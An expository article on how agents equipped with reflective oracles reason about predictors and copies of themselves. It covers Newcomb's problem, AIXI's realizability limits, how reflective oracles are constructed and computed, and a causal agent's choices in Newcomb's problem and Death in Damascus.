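# How reflective-oracle agents behave when facing predictors and copies of themselves

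## Predictors, copies and agents that learn by Bayes' rule

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose. Its standard methods run into trouble when the agent's surroundings contain something that models the agent, such as a machine that predicts its choices or a second copy of the same program. An idealised agent that learns by Bayes' rule runs into trouble even before it chooses, because the best-known agent of this kind cannot hold a true hypothesis about a machine that works out what it will do. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) described a mathematical device that removes this obstacle. The remaining question is whether being able to represent the machine that predicts it settles what the agent chooses.

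There is reason for doubt, because people who agree on every fact about a predictor can still disagree about what to do when facing it, as philosophers have for more than fifty years.

### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Their example is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as a case in which two standard principles of rational choice conflict (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box.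 The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. The choice does not cause the contents of the opaque box, so the agent's probability p that the million is there is the same for both actions. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,000,000 × p dollars, and two-boxing has an expected payoff 1,000 dollars higher. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes whatever p is, even if it is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

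An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the best expected outcome given that it takes that action, counting what the action is evidence for. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then has an expected value of 1,000,000 × q dollars, and two-boxing has 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − q). One-boxing is better when q exceeds 0.5005, so an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

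Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. One-boxers answer that they are the ones who get the million. Two-boxers reply that the predictor merely offered better boxes to people who choose badly, so getting the million doesn't show that one-boxers reasoned well. The two sides disagree about which meaning of "if" to use in "if I take one box, I will get...", and they can do so while agreeing on how accurate the predictor is and how it works.

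The same split appears without a predictor when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player either cooperates or defects, and neither can see or influence what the other does. Each cell shows the agent's payoff first and the copy's second.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 1 − 1 = 0 | 1, 1 |

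The lower-left cell comes to 5, 0: a lone defector gets 5, and the player who cooperated gets nothing.

A CDT agent defects. If it thinks the copy cooperates with probability p, defecting yields 1 + 4p, which is more than the 3p from cooperating for every p. An EDT agent reasons that a copy with the same program and the same inputs will do whatever it does. If the program is deterministic, either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so the EDT agent cooperates. If the program flips coins, the two runs can produce different actions. The EDT agent still cooperates as long as the copy matches its action with probability above 5/7, whichever action it takes.

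Game theorists usually side with CDT here because their central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, since a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone goes from 3 to 5. This test changes one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed, and it is disputed whether that makes sense for two copies of one program. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe classical game theory as built on CDT, with defection as its only rational choice between twins.

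### AIXI, an agent with every program in its prior

So far we have taken the agent's beliefs as given. The standard idealisation of an agent that learns its beliefs is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It has unlimited computing power and starts with no particular knowledge.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs. Each program models the entire world outside the agent. It takes the agent's actions one at a time and returns a percept (an observation together with a reward) after each. AIXI gives every such program some prior probability, and more to those with shorter descriptions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the class of environments AIXI considers as every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This class is a little wider than "all computable environments", the usual shorthand for it.

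AIXI predicts by averaging. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action, e for the next percept and w(ν | h) for the current weight of program ν. The mixture ξ of all the programs then gives the percept the probability

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all programs ν. Once the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), so that programs which gave the percept a high probability gain at the expense of the rest.

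For example, an agent might start with weight 1/2 on each of two programs. Under the first, pressing a button always pays 1. Under the second, it pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The agent presses the button, which leaves the weights unchanged, and then receives a reward of 1. This reward had probability 3/4 under the mixture of the two programs, so the first program's weight rises to (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3.

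AIXI plans with the same mixture. For each available action, it considers the percepts that might follow, the best action after each of those percepts, and so on into the future. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, an action that reduces uncertainty tends to improve later choices, and the expected reward already reflects this. AIXI therefore needs no separate instruction to experiment.

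In this design, the action is an input to the environment program, which matters a great deal for predictors and copies. Leike and Hutter point out that such an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, so AIXI's hypotheses give no probability to its own next action. As in the button example, only the percept changes the hypotheses' weights, not the action itself. Meulemans and colleagues characterise causal decision theory for a learning agent as updating on percepts and not on one's own actions, which is what AIXI does.

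### Realizability

An environment is *realizable* for an agent if the agent gives it positive prior probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant's survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls realizability a common assumption in Bayesian settings. Most results about AIXI depend on it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to AIXI, makes only one assumption about the environment, which is that it comes from a computable distribution.

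If the true environment has positive prior weight, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues trace this theorem to Blackwell and Dubins (1962). The environment need not be stationary, and it may contain other agents that are also learning. Convergence is fast if the true environment is simple, since the total prediction loss stays below a bound proportional to log(1/w), where w is the environment's prior weight. The theorem only covers the percepts the agent receives under the policy it actually follows, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what would follow actions the agent never takes.

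Without realizability, the mixture still predicts almost as well as any single program in the class, with a total loss at most log(1/w) worse than that program's. But *Embedded Agency* notes that the weights may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and the agent may misjudge what causes what. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, also assume realizability. In games, the same property is called a "grain of truth", and it is much harder to secure because the other players are learning too.

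### Why AIXI cannot represent its own predictor

AIXI's prior can include a program that fills the opaque box in Newcomb's problem by making a crude guess about AIXI's choice, and in some particular problem the guess might always be right. But the prior does not include a predictor that works out AIXI's choice from AIXI's own design for every possible history. AIXI is uncomputable and the hypotheses in its prior are (near enough) computable, so none of them can run AIXI.

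Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI's policy is uncomputable. If a program could compute the policy, a computable environment could run that program alongside the real agent. This environment gives reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the simulated ones, and reward 1 in every round from the first mismatch on. AIXI assigns some prior weight w to the environment because it is computable. As AIXI follows its policy, it learns to predict rewards of 0, and the reward it expects from continuing falls towards 0 and eventually below w. The environment's weight is still at least w, because it assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, and a single deviation in it would bring reward 1 in every round from then on. Deviating is therefore worth at least w, which is more than following the policy, so the policy is not optimal, contradicting its definition.

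Meulemans and colleagues add that AIXI cannot even be approximated from below, which is a looser standard, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not in the class either. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply, and two AIXIs that face each other are not guaranteed to ever predict each other correctly.

Ordinary programs can run into the same problem as AIXI, as Fallenstein and colleagues show with the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the coins match, the second if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and access to each other's source code. If the first shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But the first predicts that and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. Assuming that the first shows tails leads to a similar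 contradiction, so no pair of definite choices is compatible with both players predicting correctly. If they try to predict by simulation, the first runs the second's code, which runs the first's code, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice.

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads with probability one half, so neither can do better by favouring one side of the coin. The drawback, according to Fallenstein and colleagues, is that the description of a game must list its players as special objects, separate from the rest of the world. AIXI has no such list and can reason about an opponent or a predictor only as part of some environment program.

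More computing power does not end the regress. With a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, the players could predict ordinary programs, but they would no longer be ordinary programs themselves, and in general they could not predict each other. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives the corresponding result for pure prediction. For any deterministic oracle, the best predictor for the resulting class of hypotheses is not computable with that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute this predictor but also enlarges the class, and it cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering questions about machines that use the same oracle, and by answering at random in some cases where any definite answer would make itself false.

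## What a reflective oracle is and what it lets a predictor know

An *oracle machine* is a program that can also flip a coin with any rational bias and query an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1. Each query consists of an oracle machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M can query the same oracle. M can also be the machine making the query, since a program can contain a complete description of its own code.

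Write O(M, p) for the answer, and P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with the oracle O. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle *reflective* if it meets two conditions, for every p and for every machine M that stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

- if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle must then answer 1 at p = 0.6 and 0 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.7 neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 1, answer 0, or randomize between the two with any probabilities.

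Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when the query is the same. A table therefore describes an oracle completely if it gives, for each pair (M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. The difficulty is that the table must be correct about machines whose behaviour depends on it.

### The liar machine

The hardest case is a machine L that asks the oracle about itself and then does the opposite:

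L = 1 − O(L, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and the first condition requires x = 1, a contradiction. If x is above 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, and the second condition requires x = 0, also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. L then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so neither condition applies and the oracle can answer by flipping a fair coin. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this question with probability 1/2.

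The coin can be biased for other machines. If a machine queries the oracle about itself at p = 0.9 and outputs the opposite of the answer, the same argument shows that the machine must output 1 with probability exactly 0.9, so the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.1.

For a third machine, the value of x depends on the oracle's calls being independent. The machine queries the oracle about itself twice at p = 1/2 and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0, which has probability (1 − x)². The conditions can hold only if this probability is 1/2, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. If the oracle reused one coin flip for both calls, x would have to be 1/2.

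In each of these cases the conditions leave the oracle a single option, but this isn't always so. If a machine repeats the oracle's answer about itself at p = 1/2 instead of reversing it, x can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Many different oracles are therefore reflective, which will matter for games.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The liar machine involves only one entry in the table. A reflective oracle needs infinitely many entries to be consistent at once, and many of them depend on each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible. For a rule that assigns a set of points to each point, the theorem gives conditions under which some point belongs to its own set.

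In the proof, a point is a pair of tables. The *answer table* gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The *output table* gives, for every machine at every stage of its computation, a probability that the machine will end by outputting 1. The rule assigns to each pair of tables all its acceptable revisions.

The revised answer to (M, p) must be 1 if M's value in the old output table is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the value equals p, the answer can be any number from 0 to 1. Each value in the revised output table depends on the machine's next step. If the machine is about to flip a coin, its new value is the average of the old values for the two states it might enter, weighted by the coin's bias. If it is about to call the oracle, the weights come from the old answer table. If it has halted with 0 or 1, its new value is that output.

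Suppose a pair of tables is an acceptable revision of itself. If a machine stops, following it step by step shows that the output table gives its true probability of outputting 1. The answer table then meets both conditions, so it describes a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a pair if, among other things, the set of acceptable revisions is always convex, which means that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The liar machine shows why this is needed. For this machine the tables come down to the single number x, and the acceptable revisions are

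- only 1, if x < 1/2;
- only 0, if x > 1/2;
- every number from 0 to 1, if x = 1/2.

The value 1/2 is an acceptable revision of itself because the oracle can randomise at equality, which makes every value from 0 to 1 an acceptable revision at x = 1/2. If the oracle had to give a definite answer even at equality, the only acceptable revisions there would be 0 and 1. This set is not convex, and no value of x would be an acceptable revision of itself.

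The theorem also requires that limits of acceptable revisions remain acceptable. The only acceptable revision is 1 as x approaches 1/2 from below and 0 as x approaches 1/2 from above, so both must be acceptable at 1/2. The definition therefore can't fix the answer at equality, for instance by requiring a 1 whenever the probability is at least p.

For a finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more concrete proof, which turns the list into a game. If there are n questions, and each machine they concern calls the oracle at most B times, always with questions from the list, the game has n × (2B + 1) players. Each question (M, p) has a main player who chooses 1 or 0. Choosing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1, and choosing 0 gives a payoff of p. In a Nash equilibrium, this player chooses 1 if the probability is above p, chooses 0 if it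 is below, and may mix if the two are equal, as a reflective oracle does.

The other players keep the oracle's answers to separate calls independent. Each main player has B copy players, who supply separate coin flips with the same bias. Each copy player plays a variant of matching pennies against an auxiliary player, with payoffs that make the copy's bias equal the main player's in every equilibrium. For the liar machine, which has one question and one call, the game has three players. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game also finds the oracle's answers to the listed questions.

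### Machines that never stop

The two conditions do not cover machines that might run forever. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are programs cannot ignore these machines, since no general test can filter them out. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore prove that some oracle meets two stronger conditions. It must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. For machines that always stop and output 0 or 1, these conditions are the same as the original ones.

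Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 at every p below 0.3 and 0 at every p above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the strict version of the definition requires a single cutoff, with the answer 1 below it and 0 above it. If the cutoff is 0.35, the oracle treats the machine as if it output 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 with probability 0.65. It has moved 0.05 of the probability of running forever to output 1 and the other 0.15 to output 0.

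The cutoff turns every machine into a complete probability distribution, called the machine's *completion*. Another machine can find the cutoff by repeated halving. It asks the oracle about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. After n questions, it has confined the cutoff to an interval of length 1/2ⁿ. If a question hits the cutoff exactly, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to the right value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that this search never runs the machine whose cutoff it is finding. It uses only that machine's description, so it can't get caught in an endless loop.

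Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that lets the oracle randomise anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5 in the example. The search can then end at different points on different runs, and they take the average end point as the completed probability.

Completion also ends the regress that affects ordinary oracles, where the best predictor for a class of hypotheses always lies outside the class. With a fixed reflective oracle, the class of completed machines contains its own best predictor. Kusum describes this predictor as a machine that uses the same oracle and gives every sequence of observations at least the probability that the weighted mixture of the whole class gives it. Further hypotheses can therefore use its forecasts and still belong to the class.

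Reflective oracles are partly arbitrary, because if a machine never stops, the oracle can complete its output in any way. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for any probability distribution over infinite sequences, some machine can compute it using some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for every distribution, since there are only countably many machines. If a distribution is computable without an oracle, the same machine can produce it under every reflective oracle.

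### More than two outputs

The original oracle covers machines with two possible outputs, but agents often have more than two actions and nearly always more than two possible percepts. With only the outputs 0 and 1, the completed probability of 1 also fixes that of 0, but separate cutoffs for three outputs might not add up to 1. For a machine that never stops, the original conditions would allow a cutoff of 0.5 for each of the three, for a total of 1.5.

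Wyeth and colleagues solve this by adding the output symbol to the question, which becomes "does M output this symbol with probability greater than p?" They require the cutoffs for all symbols to sum to 1, with each cutoff at least as high as the probability that M outputs that symbol. The existence proof carries over because the set of probability distributions over a finite number of symbols is convex, so averaging two of them always yields another. They also sort symbols by type, so that the oracle completes a player's program to a distribution over actions and an environment program to a distribution over percepts.

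### How hard a reflective oracle is to compute

Kakutani's theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce an endless series of estimates that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities. There is no general way to tell how close the estimates are at any point.

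The program searches through partial oracles. It lists all possible questions, and at stage k it works with a table that gives only the first k questions answer probabilities, each a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. To check a table, it runs the machines in these questions for k steps each and adds up the probabilities of their outputs. It counts a run as having no output if the run takes longer or calls the oracle on a question outside the table. It also lowers the answer probabilities by a small margin to allow for rounding, so its estimates of the output probabilities can be too low but not too high. It rejects the table if these estimates already require an answer that the table doesn't give.

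The search then moves to stage k + 1, where it adds a question and may shift each earlier entry by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If every extension fails the check, it backtracks and tries a different table at an earlier stage. The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists. Rounded to the grid, that oracle passes the check at every stage, so at least one path continues forever. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search changes its table at any given stage only finitely often. The tables it settles on converge to a reflective oracle.

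Wyeth and colleagues extend the search to larger sets of symbols by adding a check that the cutoffs can still sum to 1. For each machine, the largest thresholds with the answer 1 for each symbol must sum to at most 1, and the smallest thresholds with the answer 0 for each symbol must sum to at least 1.

A reflective oracle can be limit computable even though it answers questions about the output of arbitrary programs. Its answers do not settle whether a program halts. The oracle may answer 1 both for a program that outputs 1 and for one that runs forever, so the answer does not reveal whether the program stopped. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* examines a simpler device with the same freedom. It returns true or false for every program and must be right about programs that halt with one of these outputs, but it may return either for the rest. The post proves that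 no single program can solve the halting problem with every such device.

Leike and colleagues prove the same for reflective oracles by contradiction. Suppose some program could decide halting correctly with probability above 1/2, whichever reflective oracle it used. Asking the limit-computable oracle O about this program at p = 1/2 would then give the right answer about halting with certainty. A program with such answers could compute any limit-computable number to a chosen accuracy, because it could check whether the estimates will ever again move by more than a given amount.

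A machine D could therefore compute, without randomness, the probability that O answers 1 to the question (D, 1/2), with an error of at most 1/3. It could then output 0 if its estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Since D's output is deterministic, O must answer this question correctly with certainty. The true probability is then either 0 or 1, so D's estimate falls on the same side of 1/2. D therefore outputs the opposite of the correct answer, which is a contradiction. The liar machine L causes no contradiction because it reverses a single random answer, so its own output is random.

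The theorem rules out a method for solving the halting problem that works with every reflective oracle. Some particular reflective oracles do solve it, because an oracle can assign outputs to a machine that never stops, and those outputs can be the sequence of correct answers about halting. No reflective oracle is computable. *Resource limited reflective oracles* describes the nearest computable version, which covers only machines with short running times.

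### What a predictor can and cannot know

A predictor in Newcomb's problem can be an oracle machine that uses the same reflective oracle as the agent. Let A be the agent's program, which outputs 1 to one-box and 0 to two-box, and let q be the probability that A outputs 1. The predictor can find q by repeated halving, and ten questions to the oracle narrow it to an interval of length 1/1024.

The predictor can also run A directly. In the previous section, two programs that tried to predict each other by simulation never reached a choice. But the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues construct make a single call to the oracle and then stop, so any program can run them to completion.

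But the predictor can't find out how the agent's next coin flip will land. As Kusum puts it, "Each oracle call uses fresh randomness." If the agent's choice depends on a question that the oracle answers at random, the predictor can ask the same question and may get a different answer. Even if it knows the agent's whole program and every number in the oracle's table, it knows only q about the coming choice.

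There are two natural ways to build the predictor. A *sampling predictor* runs the agent's program once, with fresh coin flips, and predicts whatever it outputs. A *threshold predictor* queries the oracle about whether the agent one-boxes with probability above 1/2, and predicts one-boxing if the answer is 1.

To compare them, let r be the probability with which a predictor predicts one-boxing. Prediction and choice use separate coins, so the predictor is right with probability

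r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q).

For the sampling predictor, r equals q, so its accuracy is q² + (1 − q)². The threshold predictor has r = 1 if q is above 1/2 and r = 0 if q is below 1/2, so its accuracy is the larger of q and 1 − q. At q = 1/2, every r gives an accuracy of 1/2. No predictor that commits to a prediction before the flip can do better than the threshold predictor, because for a fixed q, accuracy is linear in r and so is highest at r = 0 or r = 1.

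| Probability that the agent one-boxes | Accuracy of sampling predictor | Accuracy of threshold predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accuracy gap is widest at q = 0.75 and, by symmetry, at q = 0.25, where it is 0.125. A sampling predictor could narrow it by running the agent several times and predicting the majority outcome. Three runs raise its accuracy at q = 0.75 from 0.625 to about 0.67, and more runs bring it closer to 0.75 but never above it.

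The predictor in the usual Newcomb problem is reliable whichever choice the agent makes. The predictors here can be much less accurate for one choice than for the other, which the averages above don't show. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.9. A threshold predictor always predicts that this agent will one-box, so it is right every time the agent one-boxes and wrong every time the agent two-boxes. A sampling predictor is right 90% of the time when the agent one-boxes and 10% of the time when it two-boxes. In general, a predictor that predicts one-boxing with probability r has accuracy r if the agent one-boxes and 1 − r if it two-boxes. These add up to 1, so no predictor of this kind is reliable for both choices when the agent really randomises with a known q. Someone who doesn't know q can still learn about the prediction from the choice, because the choice is evidence about q.

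These limits don't apply to an agent that doesn't randomise. If A flips no coins of its own, and its choice depends on a question to which the reflective oracle must give a definite answer, then q is 0 or 1 and both kinds of predictor are always right.

An agent can try to avoid being predicted by making the same oracle query as the threshold predictor and doing the opposite of the answer. This makes it the liar machine, which one-boxes with probability 1/2, and both predictors are right half the time. If the agent instead queries the oracle at p = 0.9 and does the opposite of that answer, it one-boxes with probability 0.9. The threshold predictor then always predicts one-boxing and is right 90% of the time.

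## How a causal agent with a reflective oracle acts towards a predictor

A predictor that shares the agent's oracle can work out how likely the agent is to take each action. The agent can also represent the predictor, but it still needs a rule for choosing. Fallenstein and colleagues use a rule that follows causal decision theory. They consider a single choice with no learning and represent all of the agent's uncertainty about the world with one program that picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs and runs it.

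### The construction

The construction has four parts, all of which can use the same reflective oracle O.

- The *world program* W simulates the whole environment, including the agent, and returns an outcome.
- The *counterfactual model* W_A(a) returns what would happen if the agent took action a, which is 0 or 1.
- The *comparison machine* E runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) and looks up the utility u of each outcome, a number between 0 and 1. It then flips a coin that gives 1 with probability (u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1)/2, and outputs the result.
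- The agent A asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and the answer is its action: A = O(E, 1/2).

The counterfactual model must satisfy one condition, W = W_A(A). Given the agent's real action, it must return what the world program returns.

Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a world in which the agent earns $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If utility is the payment divided by $20, the two actions have utilities 1 and 0.75, and E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle must therefore answer 0, and the agent gets the $20.

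In a world this simple, the agent could run W_A itself and compare the results. But if the world contained another agent of the same type, the two would simulate each other endlessly, so A makes a single oracle call instead. The definitions are circular (A refers to E, E to W_A, and W_A possibly to A), but Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, allows programs to contain each other's code.

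### Theorem 3.1

By Theorem 3.1 in the paper, A takes an action with the highest expected utility if and only if O is reflective on the question (E, 1/2), meaning that O answers it as the two conditions require.

To prove it, write U(a) for the expected utility of W_A(a). Averaged over all the coins and oracle calls involved, E outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (U(1) − U(0))/2.

If U(1) is larger than U(0), this probability is above 1/2, so a utility maximiser must take action 1 and a reflective oracle must answer 1. If U(1) is smaller, the probability is below 1/2, so the maximiser must take action 0 and the oracle must answer 0. If U(1) and U(0) are equal, the maximiser may take either action, and the oracle may give either answer or randomise. Because the agent's action is the oracle's answer, requiring the oracle to be reflective here is the same as requiring the agent to maximise utility.

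The proof assumes that W_A stops with probability 1 for both actions, because otherwise the original conditions would not cover E. An agent with more than two actions compares action 0 with action 1, then the better of the two with action 2, and so on.

Given the definitions, the theorem's proof takes only a few lines. The hard part is proving that reflective oracles exist, which guarantees that some oracle answers the query (E, 1/2) correctly even if the world contains many programs that react to the answer.

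### The counterfactual model is an assumption

The theorem shows that the agent does best according to W_A. Fallenstein and colleagues assume W_A rather than derive it from the world program. The condition W = W_A(A) barely constrains W_A, because it only tests W_A on actions that the agent actually takes.

Suppose that in the $20 and $15 world, the agent's model wrongly predicts that action 0 pays $0. The agent then takes action 1 and gets $15, as the model predicted. The condition and the theorem both hold, but the agent gets $5 less than action 0 would have paid, because its model is wrong about an action it never takes.

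So the construction needs another source for W_A. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest one for a robot that is part of a cellular automaton, a simulated world that evolves by fixed local rules. The robot could ask what would happen if something replaced the output signal of its decision-making component with 0 or with 1. Only that signal and its effects would change. This is the standard causal reading of "if I did a". Under this reading, the agent treats the prediction as fixed, because the predictor made its own call to A and replacing the robot's output signal does not affect that call.

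### Newcomb's problem

Fallenstein and colleagues do not work through Newcomb's problem, but the answer follows from their definitions. As before, let 1 stand for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. With a sampling predictor, the world program runs A twice, once for the prediction and once for the real choice. The counterfactual model replaces only the real choice with a. (A model that also replaces the predictor's call gives a different agent.)

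Let r be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing. Under the counterfactual model, r is the same for both actions, so two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more. Dividing by the largest possible payment, $1,001,000, puts utilities between 0 and 1 and makes U(1) − U(0) equal to −1/1001 for every r. E therefore outputs 0 (two-boxing) with probability about 0.5005 and 1 (one-boxing) with probability about 0.4995.

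That is close to even, but the oracle has no margin of error, so it must answer 0, and the agent takes both boxes with certainty. (Running E to detect the gap would take about a million runs to bring the standard error down to the size of the gap.) The predictor, whether it samples or uses a threshold, therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The agent's beliefs here are all correct. Its world program contains the actual predictor, and its counterfactual model correctly implies that the opaque box is empty. A program that one-boxed with certainty would have found a million dollars in the box, but W_A doesn't model what would happen if A were a different program. Unlike AIXI, this agent can represent a predictor that works out the agent's choice from the agent's design, but it still two-boxes, as a causal agent without an oracle would.

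Uncertainty about the predictor doesn't make the agent one-box either. W might mix hypotheses, some with an excellent predictor and some with a poor one, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each hypothesis, and therefore also on average.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, one action is better whatever the prediction, but in Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, the better action depends on the prediction. The agent can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the agent will choose and is waiting there. The agent dies if the prediction is right and lives otherwise.

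To make the problem uneven, suppose that escaping to Aleppo is worth 1, surviving in Damascus is worth 0.5, and dying is worth 0. The figures that follow are worked from the definitions. Let 1 stand for Aleppo, let q be the probability that the agent goes there, and let r be the probability that Death does. The counterfactual model again leaves Death's prediction alone, so Aleppo is worth 1 − r and Damascus is worth 0.5r. E outputs 1 with probability

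(1 − r − 0.5r + 1)/2 = 1 − 0.75r.

The agent cannot be certain to go to Aleppo, because Death would then be waiting there, Damascus would be the better choice, and the oracle would have to answer 0. It also cannot be certain to stay in Damascus, because Aleppo would then be safe and worth 1. The oracle must therefore randomise, which it may do only if E outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and this requires r = 2/3.

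How the agent must behave to keep Death's probability of going to Aleppo at 2/3 depends on the type of predictor. If Death samples, r equals q, so the agent goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. If Death uses a threshold, Death goes to one city with certainty unless q is exactly 1/2. The agent must then go to Aleppo with probability 1/2, and the oracle must answer "Aleppo" to Death's question with probability 2/3. Each of the oracle's random answers makes the other possible. The oracle can randomise when Death asks about the agent's choice because the agent is equally likely to choose either city, and it can randomise when the agent asks about E because Death goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

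| | Death samples | Death uses a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Death goes to Aleppo | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Agent survives | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| Agent's expected utility | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent's expected utility is 1/3 in both columns because each city is worth 1/3 when r is 2/3. The agent survives more often against the threshold predictor, but a larger share of its escapes are in the city it values less. Changing the payoffs would change Death's probability in the threshold predictor's column but leave the agent's at 1/2.

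Other programs could do better than 1/3. Against the sampling Death, a program that flips a fair coin gets 0.375. Against the threshold Death, a program that goes to Aleppo with probability 0.49 gets 0.49, because Death then always waits in Damascus. The causal agent can't stick to either policy because it treats Death's location as given. Under both policies Aleppo would look strictly better, so the agent would go there every time, and Death would follow. It loses utility here for the same reason it loses the million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

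### Ratifiable choices

Philosophers had encountered this kind of instability well before reflective oracles. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of evidential decision theory, introduced the concept of a *ratifiable* act to deal with problems like Newcomb's. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it informally as an act that is optimal if chosen. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives a causal version, in which an option is ratifiable if, after you update your beliefs on having chosen it, no alternative has a higher causal expected utility.

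In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable because choosing it is evidence that the opaque box is empty, in which case two-boxing still pays $1,000 more. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent that learns it will one-box should expect the opaque box to contain $1 million and would want the extra $1,000 as well. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, because deciding on one is evidence that the other is safe.

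Fallenstein and colleagues describe the constraints that a reflective oracle places on randomised choices as similar to self-ratification, a condition from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. In their example, a player of matching pennies faces an opponent who predicts accurately. Showing heads is evidence that the opponent will show tails, so heads fails the condition. Tails fails for the same reason, but flipping a coin satisfies it.

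A philosopher's agent and the program A reach the same result by different methods. The philosopher's agent supposes that it has chosen, revises its beliefs about the predictor, and checks the choice again. A skips these steps because its counterfactual model runs the real predictor, which consults the real A, so the model already has the prediction's true probability. A never makes a choice that would undermine itself, because an oracle that produced such a choice would not be reflective.

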